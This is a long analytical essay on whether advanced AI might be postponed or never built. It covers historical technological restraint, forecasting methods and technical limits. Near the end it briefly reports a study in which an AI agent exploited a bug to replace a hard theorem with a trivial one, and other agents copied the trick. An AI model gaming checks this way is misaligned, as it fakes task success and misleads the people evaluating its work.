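Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He says many of them still need much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes some of them. States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. These cases are more impressive than the AI Impacts cases in one respect, because the state that builds a weapon gets the benefits.

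Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the ones nobody built. When historians do notice an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked, and that its backers would have raced to finish it if they had expected it to work.

This seems right, but it also makes the cases hard to check, because a project can end for several reasons at once. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who considered gasoline engines more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. Some of his examples were also only delays. Electric cars came back, and so did neural networks, the basis of modern AI, which Maas says may have lost decades because early money and attention went to a rival approach. The American military research agency DARPA dropped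 a ten-year program to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s, but this did not prevent such machines from being built later.

A list of restraint cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out all the technologies that people adopted without resistance. Kelly's chart has the opposite gap. These gaps hardly matter to the argument that the journalist Garrison Lovely makes in *Human-Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, published in 2025 in The Guardian and his newsletter Obsolete. Lovely quotes Sam Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" and answers that technology comes from human choices, which people have changed before. A single tempting technology that people could have built and didn't is enough to refute Altman's remark as a general law. It is not enough to show that restraint on AI is likely, and Maas does not claim that it is. *The History,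 Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, another version of his essay, warns that the analysis does not show restraint on human-level AI to be easy or even wise.

### Genome editing after He Jiankui

Most societies have decided not to use heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child's descendants can inherit the change. They have made the same decision about human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues accept as an awkward case for their determinism. Unlike with cloning, someone is known to have broken the rule on editing.

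In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had started pregnancies with embryos he had edited using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, to try to make the children immune to HIV. Scientists condemned him at once, the Chinese government charged him with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). There is still no proof that the edits protect the children.

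Almost seven years passed before a company, Cathy Tie's Manhattan Project, publicly announced that it would try to make gene-edited babies (NPR, 2025). On Vinge's reasoning, someone else should have moved in quickly, since a working method existed and its inventor was in prison. Others held back even after the violation, probably because it gave nobody an advantage that they had to match.

The restraint on embryo editing looks less secure in 2026. Undark (2026) describes a growing commercial push and names three companies interested in edited pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics. Tie's company closed in March after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin hopes to prove that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the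 risks. The argument that the technology is inevitable has also appeared, in the headline of Kleeman's (2026) Guardian profile of Tie, "There is no way to stop this".

The technique is also improving. Berita Harian's *Saintis jaya sunting DNA embrio manusia dengan lebih tepat* (2026) reported in June that a team at Columbia University had edited early human embryos more precisely than anyone before. The team used base editing, which is newer and often better than earlier CRISPR techniques, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026).

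Legal limits on heritable human genome editing have mostly held. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (November 2026) states that no country has a law explicitly permitting the practice. The reporter Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive was looking abroad, possibly to the United Arab Emirates, where Long said embryo editing is legal. Both could be true, because a practice can be legal where no law forbids it. NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that Preventive denies working toward a baby and says it does only pre-clinical research. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to allow it. The country's National Health Act still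 prohibits reproductive cloning, thirty years after scientists cloned a sheep.

Fear of punishment seems to help keep the restrictions in place. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, republished part of a 2026 column whose writer had heard from scientists who privately want looser rules. The writer said most were too timid to say so publicly, and assumed they were thinking of what happened to He Jiankui.

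But it is hard to know how much people have given up. Wits University explains that doctors cannot confirm that an edit reached every cell of an embryo without destroying the embryo, and that they cannot yet rule out unintended changes. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disease can already have clinics test their embryos and select a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75% chance of producing a child without the disease. Only in very rare cases would every embryo inherit the disorder. So far, societies have refused a risky procedure that few people need. Refusing will be harder if editing becomes safe and cheap, or can give children traits that parents want. Preventive's founder has suggested that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per attempt.

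### Nuclear power, country by country

Nuclear power is a better test of whether people will give up a technology that works. It has supplied electricity for decades, and many countries have had the knowledge and money to build it. AI Impacts compares four of these countries.

France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and was getting about 70% of its electricity from reactors fifty years later. Italy held a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later Italian government wanted to build new ones and estimated that stopping had cost more than €50 billion. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan. Germany decided to close its reactors after the same accident and scheduled the last closure for April 2023. One study found that closing half of the German plants cost $1.6 billion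 a year in operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. It valued the reduction in waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion.

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. As of early 2023, only two reactors begun after 1978 were complete or nearly complete, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

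Heninger estimates the American loss by supposing that cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year. At $20 per megawatt-hour, the switch would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so it would also save about 20,000 lives a year. These figures depend heavily on the comparison with coal. If the reactors replaced natural gas, they would save about 2,000 lives a year and hardly any money.

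The companion essay explains why this kind of restraint can outlast the politics behind it. The price of a technology usually falls by a steady fraction each time the total amount built doubles. Reactors followed that pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and the learning that would have made later plants cheaper. A country that later decides it wants nuclear power may therefore find it still too expensive. But this applies only where the learning stopped, and South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost.

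By 2026 the United States was trying to revive nuclear power. A writer for Common Dreams who doubts the industry's promises concedes that far more Americans approve of nuclear power than a decade or two ago. Heinberg (2026), in *Museletter 398*, cites a May 2025 White House order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an industry report that the world's reactors generated a record amount of electricity that year. Italy has now gone more than thirty-five years without nuclear power, longer than most people would call a postponement, but the world as a whole never gave it up.

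### What makes restraint last

These cases suggest several conditions that help restraint last, but there are too few cases to show how much each condition matters. The scores for AI below are rough judgments.

| Condition | Heritable genome editing | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low military value | Yes | Mostly, though it can help a state make bombs | Poor: potentially decisive in war |
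| High cost | No, and falling | Yes | Fair: expensive now, but computing gets cheaper |
| Visible work | No, until someone reveals a birth | Yes | Fair: data centers are visible, but their purpose may not be |
| Few capable actors | No | No | Fair: few at the frontier, with more to follow |
| Good substitutes | Yes, embryo testing | Yes, other power sources | Fair: narrower AI, for some purposes |
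| Breaches stay contained | Mostly | Mostly | Poor: one system could affect everyone |

States gave up death dust and most nuclear weapons programs despite their military value, so military value does not make restraint impossible. But those states usually had other weapons or powerful allies to rely on. Japan gave up much of its firepower without either, and its restraint ended when a better-armed rival appeared.

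Violators are easier to catch when a technology is expensive and visible. In a comparison of AI with geoengineering, Heninger guesses that human-level AI will be expensive enough to limit who can build it, but not so expensive that only the largest countries can. He also notes that computers are getting cheaper faster than aircraft. An unauthorized reactor is hard to hide, but a data center training a dangerous AI might look much like one updating a search engine. Secrecy has undermined restraint before, as when the Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons while most of the world condemned them.

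Restraint is more likely to fail when more actors are able to break it. Suppose each actor able to build a forbidden technology has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody builds it for fifty years is then 47% with three such actors and about 0.05% with thirty. On this count, AI looks manageable only as long as few organizations can build frontier systems.

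Substitutes make it less tempting to return to a technology that has been given up. Keep the Future Human, an essay that calls for global limits on AI's general capability, argues that such limits would still leave room for a huge industry making useful tools. Those tools could be an adequate substitute for superintelligence. They are less promising as a substitute for transformative AI, because a tool that only speeds up science could be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, and so bring about the change the limits were supposed to prevent.

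AI also differs from earlier technologies in other ways that make restraint harder. Maas notes that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable product along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement. AI companies also expect to keep much of the value they create, while a country considering geoengineering does not. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by the time AI Impacts drew its lessons. Scientists once treated geoengineering as off limits, but they could not easily do the same with AI because so many of them have already built careers on it.

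The last row of the table may be the most important. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, and the restraint on heritable gene editing continued after it. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so Germany can reduce its own risk by closing reactors while France keeps running them. If a single AI system could transform or endanger the world, Germany could ban advanced AI completely and still be affected by a system built elsewhere.

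## How have forecasters told "later" from "never"?

A forecast that gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2043 groups every other outcome into the remaining 70%, whether AI arrives in 2044, arrives in the year 3000 or never arrives because humans go extinct. To distinguish these outcomes, some forecasters have written scenarios, listed events that could delay or prevent advanced AI, asked experts to assume those events won't happen, or estimated the probability of each.

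### Scenario lists

In a talk for USENIX, an association of computer professionals, Vinge (2005) told the audience not to accept any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated". He recommended instead working out several credible scenarios and watching for signs of each, though he admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise.

Three of his four scenarios come from what can happen to the exponential growth of computing power. It can collapse, level off, or continue long enough to produce machines that surpass people.

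Vinge called the collapse "The Machines Stop". Chips are in almost everything and many of them are alike, so a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, might disable many at once. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who work without semiconductors, because they might save civilization. That advice makes sense only if survivors could rebuild, so this scenario is a delay unless rebuilding fails.

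The leveling off, "Legacy Software Forever", is harder to classify. Vinge offered a half-serious law that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware power doubles every two years, software then improves by the same fixed amount every two years. It would eventually pass any fixed level if the doubling continued, so advanced AI would only be delayed. But Vinge expected the trouble with software to hold back physics and materials science until the hardware leveled off too, and software would then stop at some maximum. This plateau would prevent advanced AI only if the maximum were too low for it and the plateau never ended. Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years into such a plateau.

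The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", matches none of the hardware curves. It requires only a few more years of hardware improvement, plus some "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software. A state with that much power might be able to forbid superhuman machines indefinitely, or it might want to build them.

Two years later, in the talk on what might follow if the singularity does not happen, Vinge started from a different failure, in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for faster chips then falls because nobody can use them properly, manufacturers slow down, and materials research stagnates for lack of better computers. Chips stop improving for economic reasons, even though physics may have allowed much more. Vinge described three futures that could result.

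| Future | What happens | Later or never? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Return to MADness | Nuclear war, after which humanity dwindles to extinction | Never |
| The Golden Age | A peaceful world with a population of around 3 billion | Perhaps very late |
| The Wheel of Time | Civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers | Either |

Even in the Golden Age, his happiest scenario without a singularity, Vinge thought it reasonable that the species would at some point become "something greater", and he was looking 20,000 to 50,000 years ahead. If that change involves AI, the scenario describes a very long delay.

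Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most likely of the three scenarios, but less likely than a singularity within a few decades. Each recovery gives people another chance to develop advanced AI, and each collapse might kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each cycle has a 10% chance of producing advanced AI and a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The probability that AI comes first is then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67%, and the average wait for either outcome is about seven cycles. If there were no risk of extinction, the collapses would only delay AI.

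A list like this includes only the futures its writer thought of. All of the 2007 futures begin with people failing to build advanced AI. None includes people learning how to build it and deciding not to, which Vinge's argument from competition had ruled out in 1993. A list organized around the singularity also has no obvious place for a future in which the economy absorbs superhuman machines slowly, over many decades, so that transformative AI arrives but the singularity never happens.

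### Absent defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted anyone who doubts the singularity to have to say which step they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

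1. People will create AI within centuries, unless a defeater gets in the way.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, again on that condition.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries if no defeater intervenes.

The deadlines are so long that a twenty-year pause does not change the conclusion. The conclusion depends mostly on the condition "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attaches to every step.

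A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the IEET, a technology ethics institute, that "absent defeaters" amounts to "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion almost empty.

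The published definition is narrower, covering only cases where the ability exists and nobody uses it. If the ability is missing, a premise of Chalmers's argument is false, and he cannot attribute the failure to a defeater. Diminishing returns are one such "structural obstacle." In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these increases never total more than about 21%, however many generations follow. That would rule out superintelligence by this route, but not AI of roughly human level.

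In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the case for a singularity relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Slow enough growth would make this hypothesis false even if AI eventually reached superintelligence, so it would delay superintelligence but prevent a singularity.

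Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, where people or machines don't want to continue or someone stops them. Any of these could either delay a singularity or prevent it.

| Defeater | Postpones if | Blocks if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster, such as nuclear war | Survivors rebuild | Nobody survives, or the technology never comes back |
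| Limited resources | Supplies grow or methods get cheaper | AI needs more than will ever be available |
| Disinclination | People change their minds | Every capable group stays unwilling |
| Active prevention by law, money or force | Enforcement lapses | Enforcement lasts as long as anyone could build AI |
| AI+ systems decline to build successors | A more willing system appears | The unwilling systems control the others |

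The last of these could block superintelligence but not transformative AI, because it begins only after machines have already surpassed people.

Chalmers concedes that limited resources are hard to classify, because they could count either as bad circumstances or as a sign that the ability was never there. A permanent energy shortage would mean no AI either way, but it would refute his argument only if it counted as a lack of ability.

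Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but doubts that active prevention could last indefinitely. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed, in a discussion with him, that the government would not try to stop AI because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first, which is also Vinge's argument from competition. Chalmers also considers the reply that a single AI+ that badly wants to create a greater one would be enough to overcome all reluctance. He thinks this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to hold it back.

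So the argument concludes that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, but offers little evidence about how likely something is to stop it. Chalmers acknowledges this in another paper titled *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suspected that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity first. "Perhaps so, perhaps not", Chalmers replies, and says he is happy enough with the limited conclusion.

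The economist Robin Hanson thought even that conclusion too weak to matter, because culture and rising IQ scores were already increasing intelligence, which would reach any level given enough time. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. Hanson's objection shows why the prediction needs a deadline, even one centuries away. Without a deadline, any steady growth in intelligence would eventually fulfill the prediction, whether or not AI caused it.

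### Surveys that assume science continues

Survey researchers have asked respondents to set aside events that could prevent AI from reaching a given level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported the predictions of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. "If science continues undisrupted", they gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

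That opening condition resembles the one in Bostrom's completion conjecture, which applies only while research continues. The condition plainly excludes a nuclear war that ends science. It is less clear whether it excludes a treaty against large training runs, which would disrupt AI research but not the rest of science. One respondent might allow for such a treaty while another assumes there won't be one, and nobody could tell from their answers.

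To turn the survey's figure into an ordinary forecast takes three more numbers:

P(AI by 2047) = P(AI by 2047 | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(AI by 2047 | disruption) × P(disruption).

The vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is 50%, from the survey. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious disruption, and that AI would still have a 20% chance of arriving by 2047 if one happened. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 41%.

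The chance that AI *ever* arrives also depends on whether science recovers. Suppose AI is certain to arrive eventually if research continues. If science always recovers, the nine-point gap between 50% and 41% is entirely delay. If science never recovers, AI never arrives in 24% of futures (0.8 × 30%). The survey result is equally consistent with both cases.

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains that the surveys, which began in 2016, have used almost identical questions each time to measure changes in opinion accurately. This is good practice, but it also means that the headline dates should not move if researchers become much more worried about war or more hopeful about a treaty, because respondents are told to ignore disruption. The 50% date came 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, which reflects a change in how fast researchers expected undisrupted science to go.

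The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform humans at every task, although the two events sound nearly the same. That gap is longer than the delay that would result if a war held up AI research for half a century.

The form of the question determines whether a respondent can express "never". Grace's team asks some respondents for the chance of an event by certain years, and others for the years by which the chance reaches certain levels. The table shows how two imaginary researchers would answer. The first expects a constant hazard of 2% a year. The second thinks there is a 35% chance that advanced AI is impossible, and otherwise expects a constant hazard of 3.5% a year.

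| | Certain it will come eventually | 35% sure it never will |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance within 20 years | 33% | 33% |
| Chance within 50 years | 63% | 54% |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 35 | 42 |
| Years until the chance is 90% | 115 | No such year |

These two researchers disagree about whether AI might never arrive, yet their answers are similar until the last row. In that row, the second researcher needs a "never" option, and without one has to skip the question or write down some enormous number. If an analyst then fits the answers with a curve that must eventually reach 100%, the result no longer shows the second researcher's doubt.

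The chance a forecaster gives for an event by some date is also a minimum for the chance that it ever happens, but it doesn't set a maximum below 100%. Grace points out that if the risk of extinction from AI is 5% within a hundred years, it is presumably at least 5% for all time. By the same logic, a 50% chance by 2047 implies at least a 50% chance ever, as long as science continues.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, included "never" as an answer when he surveyed members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence in 2016. One respondent said, "Centuries most likely. But not never." According to BioEdge (2025), about 25% chose "never", while 92% placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. If the 92% includes those who chose "never", about two thirds of respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually,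 but not in the foreseeable future.

A quarter is a lot, but it is hard to know what those respondents meant. A person might answer "never" because they think machines cannot be that intelligent, governments will forbid them, or civilization will collapse first. Only the first reason would make laws against superintelligence unnecessary.

### Multiplying the conditions

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated the probability of disruption, which the surveys leave out. They were entering an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. In their entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they estimated 0.4%.

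They list ten things that must all go right and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have gone right. They repeat the exercise for 2100 to check that the method can also produce high numbers.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | No longer an issue |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
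| Good, cheap robots exist at scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI systems do not cause a delay themselves | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The forecast for 2043 is low mostly because of its five technical terms, which multiply to about 1.1%. The five derailment terms (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95) multiply to about 0.38, which lowers the forecast to 0.4%.

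The derailment terms measure the chance that AI misses the 2043 deadline, no matter by how long. A treaty that moved AI from 2041 to 2046 would count as much as human extinction. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. They expect that if AI arrives by 2043, it will probably be in the last five years before the deadline, so a delay of only a few years is often enough to count. They advise anyone who expects AI within five or ten years to lower these risk estimates substantially.

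For 2100 the derailment terms multiply to about 0.72, so the chance that something derails AI is 28%, down from 62% for 2043, even though the later deadline leaves 57 more years for something to go wrong. They explain that a war, pandemic or depression could delay AI for decades and still leave time to finish before 2100, so only a lasting loss of the ability or desire to build it would count as derailment. The 28% is the closest they come to estimating the chance of prevention, but it is still tied to a date, because it would include a ban that lasted until 2101.

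Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their method is a trick, since multiplying many probabilities nearly always gives a small answer. The arithmetic is sound, because the chance that A, B and C all happen is exactly P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Forecasters go wrong when they forget to estimate each probability given that the earlier events have happened.

One example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each, so his overall chance was 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong. If the chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would have been 14%.

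Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake, and in places they clearly tried to. They raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because they expected people to be frightened as transformative AGI came close. Still, the derailments could be more closely connected than they allowed for, since a war might cause a depression. In the extreme case, where the other four derailments happen only when the most likely one does, the chance of avoiding all five is 70% instead of 38%. The forecast for 2100 then rises from 41% to 51%, but the one for 2043 rises only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so correcting this kind of error would not justify a high forecast for 2043.

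The forecast depends more on how transformative AI is defined than on the risk of disruption or deliberate delay. The contest asked about AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require deployment at scale, including robots for physical work. By Karnofsky's definition, AI that greatly sped up science could be transformative without robots, and it might be worth running at far more than their limit of $25 an hour. Dropping only the robot and cost conditions raises the forecast for 2043 to about 4%, a tenfold increase. Removing only the risk of wars, pandemics, depressions and deliberate delays would less than triple the original forecast.

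### Forecasts that depend on policy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast has separate factors, so a reader can remove the effect of deliberate delay. If neither governments nor AI systems choose to slow AI down, the two terms for such delay become 100%, and the forecast becomes 0.6% for 2043 and 48% for 2100. On their figures, deliberate restraint lowers the 2100 forecast from 48% to 41%.

It is harder to tell "later" from "never" when forecasters give only a date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. That is a technical reason for delay, but a law limiting training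 could also postpone both milestones, even if the model were right about how AI speeds up research.

Policy also affects what counts as a failed prediction. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 60% chance by 2035 without a policy slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall forecast is 50%. If governments slow AI down and advanced AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, that outcome doesn't test the 60% figure, and a critic would be wrong to count it as a miss. But a forecaster who mentions the condition only afterward can use it to excuse any miss.

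The two parts are not independent either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the odds of regulation to rise "massively" once people see computers that can think and talk and are quickly getting cheaper. If they are right, the chance of a slowdown should be highest in the futures where AI would otherwise arrive soonest. Applying the same 25% to every future would then put too much weight on the earliest dates.

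## Could technical limits stop AI, or only slow it?

Nobody would need to ban advanced AI if it were impossible or needed more electricity or computer chips than anyone could supply. Philosophers have argued for limits that no amount of effort could overcome, while engineers have predicted practical limits, often with dates that make their predictions easier to check.

### Limits in principle

Vinge named the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as people whose arguments might mean that the singularity never happens. Penrose started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. He argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so can't be following those rules. Since a computer program is a set of rules, he concluded that mathematical understanding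 is not computation, and he suspected that the brain relies on undiscovered physics.

Critics reply that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and that nobody could check this for a rulebook complicated enough to describe their own brain. Even if Penrose was right, engineers might still learn to build devices that use the new physics, so his argument would imply only a delay. Computers also seem able to do hard mathematics despite whatever they lack. AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force. They have also written hundreds of mathematical papers in a single batch, many of them with proofs that a computer can check.

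Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook to write perfect answers to notes in Chinese without understanding any of them. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. This could matter a great deal for whether a machine is conscious, or "awake" in Vinge's sense. But Searle assumes from the start that the program's answers are as good as a human's, so his thought experiment can't show that machines will perform worse than people. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI depends only on a machine's effects, such as curing cancer, and not on whether the machine understands anything.

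A more recent argument does concern performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, describes an "abstraction barrier" proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner. AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have put into words, such as force or causality, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

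If the barrier is real, each AI might stay near human level. Many fast copies working together could still outperform any human organization, but they would develop new concepts only as fast as experiments could test them. The mathematical results are weak evidence against the barrier because they came from systems that had been trained on centuries of human mathematics.

The human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is the best evidence that no physical law rules out human-level intelligence. Perfect intelligence is out of reach. No computer can run AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent, because it considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Humans can't do that calculation either, so this limit doesn't rule out human-level AI.

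### The hardware test

Vinge also said that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the design work needed for further improvement.

Processor clock speeds stalled around 2005, at about the time Vinge described, when faster chips began to overheat. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors on each chip, which suits neural networks because much of their arithmetic can run in parallel. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues, so the broader leveling off that Vinge described did not occur. It has taken more and more work to sustain this growth. They cite an estimate that continuing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it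 did in the 1970s.

Even the most pessimistic guess about hardware from Vinge's time implied only a delay. Some participants at the 1992 workshop he described thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys increased by a factor of 1.5 each year, that gap would close in about 57 years, or by 2049. Larger budgets would close it sooner.

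### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software would be the real obstacle. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because it would require a massive acceleration of science.

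He and Greaves called the underlying problem the "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find, so each further step takes more work. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared this to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy because a programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. They acknowledged that rare, unexpected insights could change this.

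In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticizing. Kurzweil has long argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that specifies it can be compressed to tens of millions of bytes. That limits how much information the design contains, but a short specification can still be very hard to decipher.

Neither man's argument turned out to matter much. Neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how the brain produces thought, so Allen may have been right about the brake. AI researchers avoided it by taking the third of his routes and training large neural networks on examples, which works even though nobody fully understands the resulting networks. Allen's analogy suggests why this was possible, since engineers built airplanes without being able to simulate a bird. His deadline of 2045 has not arrived,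 but progress no longer depends on the science he expected to be slow.

### Running out of text, and the "scaling wall"

Language models learn from text, and the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than the models do. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, predicted that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the date to between 2026 and 2032.

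Scaling up AI models has always brought diminishing returns. This was true before November 2024, when The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported disappointing gains from the leading companies' largest new models and many commentators concluded that AI had hit a wall. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute reduces the error by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). A company can keep improving its models at this rate by multiplying its compute, but at some point it will be unable to afford the next increase.

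Companies found another use for the compute in reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced two months before those reports. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. One method of training may have reached a limit, but AI as a whole advanced faster afterward.

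The same change eased the shortage of text. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. But if it uses extra computing time on a problem and developers keep only the better answers, those answers can help train the next model. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues report that the stages of training that follow the initial training on text have begun to match or overtake it as the largest use of compute.

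This method needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily grade a business plan. Even automatic checks can fail. In a study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents were proving theorems at a simulated conference when one found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. A shortage of text now matters less, but a shortage of trustworthy tests could slow AI. Nobody has a general method for testing abilities beyond the human level.

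### Epoch's limits to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030 under four separate constraints. The table gives its ranges as multiples of the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

| Constraint | Why it limits training | Largest run by 2030, relative to GPT-4 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Data centers need new plants and transmission lines | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Still ahead; companies are building gigawatt sites |
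| Chips | Factories can expand packaging and memory production only so fast | 5,000 to 2.5 million times | Still ahead; moving data between chips also wastes capacity |
| Data | Models need more text, images and video | 3,000 to 10 million times | Eased by generated data |
| Latency | Each training step takes a minimum time, and steps must follow one another | 150,000 to 5 million times | Still ahead |

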